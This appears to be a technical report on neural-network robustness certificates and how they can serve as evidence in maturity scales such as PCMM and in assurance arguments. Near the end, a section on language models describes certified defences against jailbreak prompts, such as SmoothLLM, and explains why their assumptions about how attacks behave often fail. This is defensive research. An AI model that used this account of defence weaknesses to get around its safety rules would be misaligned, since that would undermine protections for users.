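# Formal robustness certificates as evidence in maturity scores and assurance arguments

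## What certificates, maturity levels and assurance arguments are

A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee about one answer of a neural network, the kind of program behind most present-day image recognition. A typical certificate guarantees that an image classifier, which sorts pictures into categories, will give the same answer for every version of a particular photograph in which no pixel's colour values change by more than 1/255 of their range. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the largest allowed change is one step, which is too small for anyone to see.

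Researchers already look for guarantees of this kind on networks meant for vehicles. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition for proof-finding programs that includes networks that recognise German road signs. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) includes a case study of a runway classifier for aircraft. A manufacturer who holds certificates for such a classifier knows something true about it, but it is less obvious what that knowledge adds to trust in the car or the aircraft. Engineers have two established ways to take certificates into account. They can count them towards a grade on a maturity scale, or use them as evidence in an assurance argument, which has to connect them to the claim that the system is safe.

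### Classifiers, adversarial examples and local robustness

A neural network is a function that turns a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a picture, into another list of numbers. It works in layers, as Kwiatkowska and Zhang explain in *When to Trust AI* (2023). Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A training procedure sets the weights beforehand, adjusting them until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples labelled with the right answers. A classifier is a network that outputs one score per category, and its answer is the category with the highest score.

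Kwiatkowska and Zhang work through a toy network with two inputs and two scores. For the input (1, 0), the scores are 4 and −9, so the network's answer is the first category. The first score is the output of a ReLU, so it can never be negative, and the second consists only of negated ReLU outputs, so it can never be positive. This proves, without any test runs, that the first score is at least as high as the second for all of the infinitely many possible inputs. For networks with millions of weights, people search for such proofs with a verifier, a program that tries to prove a property of a network and returns proved, counterexample or unknown.

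People want proofs because trained networks can fail in ways that ordinary testing misses. An adversarial example differs only slightly from an input that the network classifies correctly, but gets a different answer. In one dashboard-camera photograph that Kwiatkowska and Zhang reproduce, turning a single pixel green changes the classifier's answer from a red traffic light to a green one. They concede that the example is somewhat artificial, but also cite cars on the market that have misread traffic signs and a physical attack in which someone altered the digit 3 on a sign.

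Local robustness is the absence of adversarial examples near one input: the network's answer stays the same for every input within a stated distance of it. A robustness certificate is a proof that local robustness holds at that input, or a guarantee of it with a stated probability of error. The distance up to which the certificate holds is its radius, and all the changed inputs that it covers make up its perturbation set. In the opening example the distance between two pictures is the largest change to any one pixel value, so every pixel may move at once, each by up to 1/255. (Many definitions, including the one in *When to Trust AI*, also require the unchanging answer to be the right one, which means that somebody has to supply the label.)

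Even a radius of one brightness step contains far too many images to test individually. A colour photograph of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values. If each can stay the same or change by one step up or down, the perturbation set holds up to 3 to the power 12,288 different image files, a number with more than 5,800 digits. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, contrast exhaustive testing with calculation for networks that steer a car in a driving simulator. One of their calculations covers 133 camera positions along a road and allows a disturbance such as fog to have any strength at each position. Testing only ten strengths per position, in every combination, would require 10 to the power 133 cases, whereas the calculation took minutes.

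Verifiers fail on some pictures, and many others cannot be certified because an adversarial example exists. Results are therefore usually summarised as certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that also have a certificate at a given radius. On TinyImageNet, a research collection of small photographs in 200 categories, the better of two networks that Ladner and colleagues list classifies 41.89 percent of 10,000 test pictures correctly, and its certified accuracy at a radius of 1/255 is 28.35 percent. On another 401 pictures, the verifier ran for 1,000 seconds without reaching a verdict. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports 28.19 percent for the same collection and radius with a different training method. Both networks misclassify more than half the pictures. Results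 are much better on simpler tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, where the method of Melis and colleagues reaches 98.53 percent certified accuracy at the far larger radius of 0.1 of the brightness range.

### Maturity levels

A maturity level is a grade on an ordered scale, which an assessor awards when a model, or the work done on it, meets a list of criteria. The scale that matters most here is the Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM), which Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano (2007) set out in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation*. They worked at Sandia National Laboratories, which serves the US nuclear weapons programme, and they had large physics simulations in mind, not neural networks. Engineers use such simulations to judge reactors, waste stores and weapons under conditions that nobody can test. PCMM summarises on one page how much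 work supports a simulation result, which a decision maker needs to know.

The page is a table of six rows and four columns. The rows are the elements of a simulation effort:

- how faithfully the model represents the geometry of the system
- how well founded its physics is
- whether the code is free of errors
- how large the numerical errors in the solution are
- how the results compare with experiments
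- how thoroughly the analysts have treated uncertainty

The columns are levels 0 to 3, and each cell lists what an assessor should find. The row for checking the code is typical.

| Level | Typical use of the simulation | What the assessor should find for the code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low consequence, such as a scoping study | Judgment only; minimal testing; few or no software-quality procedures |
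| 1 | Moderate consequence, such as design support | Quality procedures in force; routine software tests; some comparisons with benchmarks |
| 2 | High consequence, such as support for qualifying a product | Convergence tests for some algorithms; benchmark solutions for some features; some peer review |
| 3 | High consequence, with decisions resting on the simulation | Convergence tests for all important algorithms; rigorous benchmark solutions for all important features; independent peer review |

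The criteria accumulate, so an element at level 2 must also satisfy everything under level 1. An effort that meets only some of a level's criteria can get a fractional score, such as 1.5. The result is six scores, one per row, which are 1, 2, 1, 0, 1 and 0 in Oberkampf and colleagues' worked example. The scores apply to the modelling work, not the accuracy of its predictions. They are intended for project managers, funders and the people who act on the results, who can repeat the assessment later to see whether the work has progressed.

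Sandia has since tried to apply the idea to machine learning. Acquesta (2024), in *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications*, describes PCMM as a procedure for collecting evidence and sketches a version with headings such as data representation and explainability. In that version, validation and the treatment of uncertainty transfer easily. Checking the code and the solution is harder, because a learned model does not start from equations that can be solved correctly or incorrectly.

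### Assurance arguments

An assurance argument is a structured case that a claim, such as that a system is safe enough, follows from stated evidence and premises. Regulators and customers in many safety-critical industries expect one before they accept a system. The argument is a series of connected claims, with the most general at the top and evidence at the bottom. A small invented example for a car that reads road signs has four lines.

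An assurance argument might claim that a car responds safely to speed limits on city roads. A supporting sub-claim is that small disturbances of the camera image do not change which speed limit the classifier reads. The evidence for the sub-claim is a set of robustness certificates at radius 1/255 for 9,000 of 10,000 test pictures of signs. The argument also relies on the premise that disturbances on city roads stay within that radius.

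The claim is what the manufacturer wants others to accept. The sub-claim is a narrower statement that helps to establish it. A real argument would have many sub-claims, including some about braking, map data and camera failure. The evidence is a document that others can open and check. The premise is a statement that the argument needs in addition to its evidence, and it needs its own support. The certificates in this example cannot provide that support because they contain no information about city roads, so someone has to measure what the camera sees there.

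Two notations for such arguments are in common use. In the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), claims appear as rectangles called goals, items of evidence appear as circles called solutions, and arrows show what supports what. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) also has a symbol for an assumption, a statement that the author deliberately leaves without support. Marking a premise as an assumption usefully makes it visible, but the premise still needs support. The other notation, Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), comes from the British safety consultancy Adelard. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* places an optional element between a claim and its support to explain the approach, such as arguing subsystem by subsystem. A later, stricter variant called Assurance 2.0, which Rushby (2024) summarises, usually adds a side-claim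 to each step to explain why the sub-claims are enough.

An assurance argument can be clearly structured and still be unsound. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that using its notation does not establish that an argument is true. The international standard for assurance cases, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering. Systems and software assurance. Assurance case*, requires a top-level claim, argumentation, evidence and explicit assumptions, but sets no requirements for their quality. Laying out the argument this way lets a critic see which step to challenge.

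Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) give argument templates for learned components in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. They start from the safety requirements of the whole system and work down to the component. Their examples of evidence from formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check a system, include local robustness. For a robustness certificate, the evidence consists of the inputs the verifier checked and the size of the region around each. Hawkins and colleagues also ask developers to justify in writing that the property the verifier proved is an adequate stand-in for the safety requirement.

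### What a result shows and what follows from it

The same certificates can be used for both a maturity score and an assurance argument, but a problem elsewhere in the case affects the two differently. Suppose a maturity scale awards a level for formal verification of robustness, and the road-sign team earns it by running a verifier. Then somebody finds that rain on the lens shifts many pixels by far more than 1/255. The team keeps its level, because it did do the verification. But the four-line argument above no longer supports its sub-claim, although every certificate in it is still true. Hawkins and colleagues describe this gap when they remark that robustness to pixel changes below 0.06, for one picture, provides little information about rain.

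A maturity level records that a criterion was met, whereas an assurance argument must include the conclusions drawn from the result. Aviation regulators therefore have a practical interest in how much a robustness certificate should count towards trusting a component, and whether it should count differently in a score and in an argument. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that the European and US agencies, EASA and the FAA, ask in their guidance for evidence that a model behaves stably and robustly across the whole range of conditions it is meant for, but that Reluplex, an early and influential verifier, needed so much computation that in practice it was confined to bounded local regions of the input space.

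An argument that runs from local certificates to a safe vehicle or aircraft needs five premises.

1. Deployed network: the network that runs in the vehicle, on its own hardware and with its own arithmetic, gives the same answers as the network that the verifier analysed.
2. Correct label: the answer that the certificate shows to be stable is the right answer, for the given input and for everything in the perturbation set.
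3. Relevant perturbations: the perturbation set contains the changes that weather, dirt, motion, sensor noise or an attacker will in fact make to the input.
4. Operational coverage: the certified inputs support a conclusion about the component's failure rate per input, the probability that it answers wrongly on the next input drawn from its operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs it meets in use.
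5. System effect: given the rest of the system, that failure rate keeps hazards, the states of the whole system that can lead to harm, acceptably rare.

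## How a robustness certificate is computed and what it states

All five premises concern things a certificate does not establish. What it establishes depends partly on the method, because some methods give a proof about the network itself and another gives a statistical guarantee about a modified version of it.

### The formal definition

Take a classifier f, an input x, a measure of distance d and a radius ε. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks built for certification, call f robust at x with radius ε if

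f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

This property is called local robustness. Two measures of distance are common, and a radius is hard to interpret without knowing which one it uses. The first is the largest change to any single input value, as in the example of 1/255. The second is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

For any input, the largest radius for which the definition holds is the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call this the maximal safe radius. A certificate gives a lower bound on it, and an adversarial example gives an upper bound. There is often a gap between the two bounds, which leaves the exact radius unknown.

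Researchers compute a certificate by restating the definition as a minimisation problem. A classifier's margin is the score of its chosen category minus the highest score of any other, and its answer cannot change while the margin stays positive. A verifier therefore has to show that the smallest margin anywhere in the perturbation set is above zero. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) state the task this way in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. Methods differ in how they compute a lower bound on that smallest margin.

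A network with two inputs is small enough to do this by hand:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- s = h1 − h2 − 0.1

The network outputs "class A" if s is positive and "class B" if s is negative, so s is the margin for an input in class A. At the input (0.8, 0.2), h1 is 0.6, h2 is 0 and s is 0.5, so the network outputs class A. How far can both coordinates move before the predicted class can change?

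### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation replaces each input and computed value with a range that is certain to contain it, and carries these ranges through the network layer by layer. Suppose each coordinate may change by up to 0.1. Then x1 lies between 0.7 and 0.9, and x2 between 0.1 and 0.3. The difference x1 − x2 lies between 0.4 and 0.8, and x1 + x2 − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2. ReLU leaves the first range unchanged and cuts the second to between 0 and 0.2. The score is therefore at least 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Since this is positive, the answer is proved for every input in the permitted square.

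If the permitted change is 0.2, the same arithmetic gives h1 ≥ 0.2 and h2 ≤ 0.4, so s is at least −0.3. Because this lower bound is negative, the verdict is unknown. The answer may still stay the same for every permitted input, since the bound combines the worst case for h1, which requires x1 at its lowest, with the worst case for h2, which requires x1 at its highest, and no single input has both.

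Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe a tighter version that tracks how each quantity depends on the inputs and encloses each ReLU between straight lines. With a permitted change of 0.2, x1 + x2 − 1 runs from −0.4 to 0.4, and over that range ReLU never rises above the line 0.5(x1 + x2 − 1) + 0.2. Replacing h2 with this line gives s ≥ 0.5x1 − 1.5x2 + 0.2, and the right-hand side has a minimum of −0.1, at x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.4. Part of the influence of x1 now cancels, so the bound improves from −0.3 to −0.1, but the verdict is still unknown.

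### Exact search

The remaining looseness comes from h2, because the bound has to cover that ReLU being either on or off. The verifier can remove it by treating the two cases separately. If x1 + x2 is at most 1, h2 is 0, and s = x1 − x2 − 0.1, which is at least 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. If x1 + x2 is more than 1, h2 equals x1 + x2 − 1, x1 cancels, and s = 0.9 − 2x2. Since x2 is at most 0.4, the score is again at least 0.1. The score is positive in both cases, so the answer is proved at 0.2. The bound is also exact, because the point (0.6, 0.4) has a score of 0.1.

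With a permitted change of 0.3, the permitted inputs include the point (0.5, 0.5). At that point, h1 and h2 are both 0, the score is −0.1, and the network outputs class B. This one counterexample disproves local robustness at a radius of 0.3.

"Unknown" means that the verifier could not settle whether the network is robust, while "refuted" means that it found a counterexample. At 0.2 the network was robust, but the interval method failed to show it. Counting unknowns as failures therefore underrates the network, and leaving them out of a report overrates it. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but outsiders usually have to trust the program that found a proof. Verifiers do sometimes report wrong results, for example because of rounding errors. Ladner and colleagues name separately checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for their competition.

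Larger networks need the same procedure many times. With 50 undecided ReLUs there are 2^50 combinations of on and off, or about 10^15. Branch and bound avoids visiting most of them. The verifier splits one undecided ReLU, bounds the score in each half, drops any half whose bound is already positive, and splits the rest again. In the worst case the work still grows exponentially. Deciding local robustness for ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Brau and colleagues note, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network.

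α,β-CROWN, the most successful verifier in the annual competition, combines these steps. According to Ladner and colleagues, it computes linear bounds on graphics processors, which allows it to handle many branches at once. The line underneath an undecided ReLU may have any slope between 0 and 1 and still give a valid bound, and the program adjusts these slopes (the α in its name) to push the bound up. After a split it feeds the condition of each case back into the bound through further adjustable numbers (the β). Extra constraints derived during the search tighten the result again.

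Constraint solving is an older way to do an exact search. The user writes the network as equations and inequalities, then adds the permitted range of the inputs and the condition that the network's answer is wrong. A solver looks for values that satisfy all of these constraints. If it finds some, they are a counterexample, and if it shows that none exist, it has proved local robustness. α,β-CROWN falls back on a method of this type for smaller networks.

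### Lipschitz bounds

A different approach needs no search. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. If the margin is 0.5 and can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, it cannot reach zero within 0.25. For classifiers with one score per category, Brau and colleagues give the radius in Euclidean distance as

radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 × L),

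where L limits the change of the whole list of scores. Once somebody knows L, each certificate costs a single run of the network.

A good L is hard to find. The easy way is to multiply the constants of the layers. In the small network, each layer can at most double the largest change to any coordinate, so the product is 4 and the radius is 0.5/4 = 0.125. Working through the on and off states of the two ReLUs shows that the score never changes by more than 2 per unit, so the radius is 0.5/2 = 0.25. That is the maximal safe radius at this input, since s is exactly 0 at (0.55, 0.45).

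| Method | Lower bound on s at a change of 0.2 | Verdict at 0.2 | Proves any change below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.3 | Unknown | 0.125 |
| Linear bounds | −0.1 | Unknown | About 0.167 |
| Branch and bound | 0.1 | Proved | 0.25 |
| Lipschitz, constants of layers multiplied | −0.3 | Unknown | 0.125 |
| Lipschitz, exact constant | 0.1 | Proved | 0.25 |

In deep networks, the product of the layers' constants is usually so large that the certificates are useless. Designers therefore build networks in which no layer can enlarge a change to its input, and train them to produce wide margins. Brau and colleagues compare such a network with an ordinary ResNet-56 on the same small photograph. The ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but this falls to zero within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07. The network with the built-in limit has a certified radius of about 0.24.

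### Randomized smoothing

Unlike the methods so far, which analyse the inside of a network, randomized smoothing treats it as a black box. The developer takes any classifier, adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs the classifier on each copy and counts the answers. This procedure defines a smoothed classifier, whose answer is the category the original classifier is most likely to return under the noise. The certificate holds only for the smoothed classifier, so a vehicle that runs the original network once per picture, without noise, gets no guarantee.

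Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a critical paper on what certificates contribute to security, give the usual formula for the radius in Euclidean distance:

radius = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, pA is a lower bound on the probability of the top category, and pB is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes about 1.28. Brau and colleagues explain that the formula works because the smoothed classifier's converted probabilities can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever the original classifier does. This bound is a known Lipschitz constant, so the formula is again a margin divided by a rate of change.

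Suppose the noise is 0.5, there are two categories, and the top one has a probability of at least 0.9. The other has at most 0.1. These bounds convert to 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. For a colour photograph of 64 by 64 pixels, that allows one colour value to change by 64 percent of its range, or all 12,288 values to change by about one and a half brightness steps each.

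Nobody can compute pA exactly, so the developer estimates it from the votes and states a confidence level. Even if all of 100 noisy copies get the same answer, the developer can conclude with 99.9 percent confidence only that pA is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75 at this noise level. With 10,000 unanimous copies, the radius rises to about 1.6. At 99.9 percent confidence per picture, a set of 10,000 smoothing certificates may contain around ten that overstate the evidence. The other methods have no such error rate, provided the verifier is sound.

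Smoothing works with almost any network, which is its main attraction. But every certified answer takes many runs of the network, and the network has to classify noisy pictures well enough to produce a clear majority.

### Certified accuracy and global robustness

Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the model answers correctly and that also have a certificate. It is a lower bound on the share that are correct and truly robust because, as Brau and colleagues point out, some robust inputs never get a certificate.

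The difference can be large enough to reverse a comparison. Ladner and colleagues list two networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, at a radius of 2/255. The narrower network has a certified accuracy of 66.04 percent, and α,β-CROWN ran out of time on another 6.58 percent of the pictures. The wider one has a certified accuracy of 60.28 percent, with 14.33 percent undecided. If both networks were robust on all their undecided pictures, the wider one would lead by 74.61 to 72.62 percent. The certified figures show that the narrower network is easier to verify, but they don't establish which network is more robust.

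Global robustness is a property of the whole network. It requires that no two inputs within ε of each other, anywhere, get different answers. No useful classifier meets this requirement literally, because any classifier with more than one answer has a boundary between them, and two inputs can lie just on either side. In the small network, (0.56, 0.44) gets class A and (0.54, 0.46) gets class B. The definition that Cullen and colleagues give therefore lets the classifier abstain, and forbids only assigning different classes to two inputs within ε of each other. If the small network abstained whenever s lay between −0.1 and 0.1, it would be globally robust at 0.1. Two inputs with different classes would then have scores more than 0.2 apart, and because s changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, the inputs would be more than 0.1 apart.

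Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, class global robustness as a hyper-property, one that relates several runs of the network to each other. The standard input format for verifiers could not then express such properties, since it could refer to only one network at a time, but the format introduced for the 2026 competition can. Most published certificates are still local, and however many there are, they do not cover the inputs between the certified regions.

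### What verifiers can handle at present

In the main part of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues gave 13 verifiers 3,373 problems, most with a time limit of a few minutes or less. α,β-CROWN came first, deciding 3,164 of them with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108. A deliberately simple program, which tries a quick attack and then linear bounds without splitting, found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs. Quick attacks therefore find most of the counterexamples, but most of the proofs need a longer search with splitting.

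The totals mix very different problems. The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on six of the sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Road-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
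| Image classifiers, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifier, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16, large photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The ACAS Xu problems test whether networks follow their designers' rules about what an aircraft should do across a whole region of situations, which is different from local robustness in the sense used here. Each network receives five measurements, such as the distance and relative direction of another aircraft, and recommends a turn. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a rule that the network must not report "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. An engineer can connect such a rule to safety far more directly than a stable answer near one photograph. These rules can be written because the inputs are few and have a physical meaning. Some of the problems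 originally took days, but three verifiers now decide all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 problems for VGG-16, where the permitted changes range from a single pixel to the whole picture, but left 77 open for transformers that are about two thousand times smaller. Transformers are the type of network behind language models. They contain attention layers, which multiply computed values by each other, and this is harder to bound than a ReLU. (Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the set contains almost no problems with known counterexamples, so it would hardly expose a verifier that proves too much.)

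These shares are also not rates for typical pictures. The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer sets exclude pictures that basic linear bounds can certify, in order to make the sets harder. For the transformers, pictures for which an attack succeeded were also removed.

The road-sign result is the most sobering for the car example. The networks use only weights of plus or minus one, which suits cheap hardware, and the best of them classifies 96.45 percent of German test signs correctly. The 45 problems cover three pictures per network at radii from 1 to 15, presumably in brightness steps. No verifier proved robustness for any of the problems, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36. Nine pictures are a tiny sample, but they show that a network can have good ordinary accuracy and still receive no certificates.

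More computing time would probably not change the results much. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, report that α,β-CROWN won every VNN-COMP from 2021 to 2025. They add that it solved the vast majority of its problems in the 2025 competition within five minutes and few after that (results in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

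### What certified training costs

Ordinary networks are hard to certify, so developers train networks with certification in mind. During training, the program computes interval bounds for each picture and uses them to calculate a worst-case error, an upper limit on how badly the network could do anywhere in the perturbation set. It then adjusts the weights to reduce a mixture of this worst-case error and either the ordinary error or the error under an actual attack. Kaulen and colleagues find it somewhat surprising that intervals, the loosest of the bounds, give the best results in training.

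The networks pay for this in ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, conventionally trained networks have long exceeded 95 percent. The certifiably trained ones in the 2026 competition do much worse, as Ladner and colleagues report:

| Radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Narrower | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| 2/255 | Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% |
| 8/255 | Narrower | 57.19% | 35.49% |
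| 8/255 | Wider | 57.74% | 34.60% |

At 8/255, a change that is still small to the eye, the network misclassifies more than 40% of undisturbed pictures. A safety engineer therefore has to weigh certificates against accuracy, because a network that makes more mistakes on undisturbed inputs may well be more dangerous in use, even if it has many more certificates.

The balance between ordinary and certified accuracy depends on how heavily the developer weights the worst-case error, so a single pair of figures is weak evidence about a training method. Kaulen and colleagues used an optimiser to search each method's settings for the best combinations of the two. They found that many earlier results came from poorly tuned settings and that recent progress was smaller than the original papers had suggested, especially at larger radii. No method was best throughout. SABR did well where ordinary accuracy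 was high, and MTL-IBP, which produced the networks in the table, gave stronger certificates. Le and Cao found that certified accuracy can also vary widely between training runs that differ only in their random seed.

More training data raises certified accuracy, but slowly. Brau and colleagues cite measurements on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set added about 5 percent. At that rate, each further gain of that size requires twice as much new data as the one before.

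### Certificates for language models

No large language model has a certificate like those for image classifiers. One obstacle is that text is made of separate symbols, so a word cannot be changed by 1/255 the way a pixel value can. Another is that the output is a sequence in which each word depends on those before it. Brau and colleagues also explain that attention layers have no Lipschitz constant unless they are redesigned, and they know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of conventional image networks. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that process both images and text, concludes that certificates fit the parts that encode images but remain largely out of reach for text generation and instruction following.

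Researchers have instead certified narrower things. The most conventional example is a set of problems in the 2026 competition that tests small classifiers used alongside a language model. One classifier recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and another handles medical questions. A separate model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier must show that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in a box drawn around the numbers for a sentence and its paraphrases. α,β-CROWN decided all 1,080 problems, 662 of which had counterexamples. The proofs cover only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the model that produces the 30 numbers, so a new paraphrase may fall outside the box.

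Other work adapts smoothing to prompts. SmoothLLM, a defence against "jailbreaks" (prompts written to make a model ignore its safety rules), randomly alters characters in copies of a prompt and combines the responses. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds in practice, because attacks become less successful gradually as more characters change, and replaced the assumption with one that allows a small probability of success. The resulting guarantee is more believable but still depends on how attacks behave. A certificate for an image classifier covers every input within the radius, however an attacker found it, so it needs no such assumption.

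*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) also replaces Gaussian noise with changes suited to text. It keeps the developer's instructions fixed and treats only the user's query as open to attack. Many chat services work this way, but the approach doesn't account for an attacker who can alter the developer's instructions.

Some certificates cover non-adversarial changes to a prompt, meaning changes that nobody chose in order to do harm. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) certifies how well a model performs on versions of a known prompt altered in this way. The guarantee allows a stated share of failures, for example one in ten, and it requires access to the unaltered prompt, which may never be available when the model is in use. Unmodified models qualified for such certificates only on certain tasks and to a limited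 extent.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) addresses attackers who tamper with the training data. It starts from a method that divides the data into separate parts and trains a model on each, so that a few corrupted documents can affect only a few of the models. Certifying a single word is not enough for generated text, because changing an early word changes the context for every later one. The perturbation set consists of altered training datasets, so the certificate does not protect against a cleverly worded prompt.

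## What maturity scales reward when they reward formal verification

A maturity scale can credit robustness certificates only through a criterion, and the wording of that criterion determines what a team has to show. For the road-sign classifier, the author of a scale might choose any of these:

- Activity: the team has run a sound verifier on the classifier.
- Result: the classifier's certified accuracy is at least 80 percent at a radius of 1/255.
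- Adequacy: the classifier's certified accuracy reaches a figure, at a radius, that somebody has derived from the disturbances on real roads and the errors that the car can tolerate.

The activity criterion is easy to meet. In the 2026 competition no verifier proved robustness for any of the road-sign problems, yet a team that owned those networks could truthfully report that it had done formal verification. The team would deserve some credit for knowing that its networks are fragile, but a manager who sees a tick next to "formal verification" will probably assume that the verifier proved them robust.

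A result criterion rules this case out if it fixes the radius. Certified accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows, and at a radius of zero it equals ordinary accuracy. If the scale leaves the radius open, a team with a capable verifier and a classifier that is right on 96 percent of the pictures can reach a threshold of 80 percent by choosing a small enough radius. Fixing one radius for everybody makes scores comparable, but the usual values of 1/255, 2/255 and 8/255 are research conventions that nobody derived from real viewing conditions, such as a dirty windscreen.

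An adequacy criterion needs that derivation, which no verifier can produce. The criterion also ties the grade to one use. The same certificates could be adequate for a car that only displays the speed limit but inadequate for one that brakes by itself.

### Why PCMM leaves requirements out

PCMM, the Sandia scale for physics simulations, consists mostly of activity criteria. Its row for uncertainty, for example, covers how analysts study uncertainty and sets no limit on how large the uncertainty may be. At level 0 the analysts run only deterministic calculations. At level 1 they informally study how sensitive the outputs are to the inputs. Level 2 requires quantitative studies of most parameters, with random variation kept separate from lack of knowledge. Level 3 requires comprehensive studies that rest on no significant assumptions and have passed independent review.

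Oberkampf and colleagues state that PCMM does not assess whether the predictions, or the engineered system, meet the application's requirements. They concede that this may be the most important issue for a decision maker, but exclude it for two reasons. Whether a prediction is accurate enough is a design decision, not a measure of how capable the modelling effort is. Accuracy requirements also change with budgets, schedules, trade-offs between subsystems and the decision maker's risk tolerance. NASA's was the only one of the four earlier ranking methods they reviewed that separated maturity from adequacy, and they consider that separation a major step forward.

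In one of their examples, a team at level 0 for uncertainty starts running multiple simulations and discovers that variation in the strength of welded joints has a large effect. Its score for that row rises to 1. Its predictions are no more accurate than before, but the decision maker now knows about the welds. By the same logic, a team whose verifier finds hundreds of counterexamples should gain maturity, even though the news about its network is bad.

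The row for numerical error is a partial exception because levels 2 and 3 require results. Level 2 requires estimates showing that the errors are small for some outputs and conditions, and level 3 requires this for all important outputs over the whole range of conditions. Oberkampf and colleagues justify these requirements by arguing that a comparison with experiments means little if numerical error contaminates the simulation. For the same reason, PCMM caps the scores for validation and uncertainty at two levels above the lower of the scores for checking the code and checking the solution.

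Requirements enter only in a second pass, when the project states which level it needs in each row. For the worked example introduced earlier, the comparison looks like this:

| Element | Assessed | Required | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Physics | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Code | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Numerical solution | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Comparison with experiments | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Uncertainty | 0 | 3 | 3 |

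This table shows a project manager where the effort is lagging. Meeting the required levels does not establish that the simulation is adequate, because they mostly specify what work must be done. A team could close all four gaps and still have a simulation that is too inaccurate for its purpose.

### Where a certificate would fit in the machine-learning version

Sandia's adaptation of PCMM to machine learning keeps this emphasis. In *A Framework for Evaluating the Maturity Level of Machine Learning Explanations*, Goode, Acquesta and colleagues (2024) sum up the question behind each PCMM cell as "Have you done something that meets this requirement?", in contrast to asking whether the team used a specific method. Under their draft criteria for explanations of what a model does, a team reaches level 1 by applying some explanation methods, level 2 by also assessing whether the explanations are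 credible, and level 3 by doing both comprehensively. A team that uses a black-box model must also justify choosing it over a simpler one, with more rigour at each level.

Leaving the method open makes sense in a field that changes quickly and, as Goode and colleagues note, has no agreed standards for explanations. A criterion that named α,β-CROWN might be out of date in a few years. For robustness, however, the choice of method matters a great deal. If a cell required a team to "assess the effect of small input changes", the team could satisfy it with either a robustness certificate or an attack program that found no adversarial example. The certificate rules out every adversarial example within its radius, but a better attack might still succeed where the first one failed.

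The rows for checking the code and the solution, which Sandia's version merges into one, sound most suitable for formal verification. Acquesta calls the merged row one of the hardest elements to define. A large enough network can provably approximate practically any function, but Acquesta points out that this is not enough in practice, since training can get stuck at a poor set of weights.

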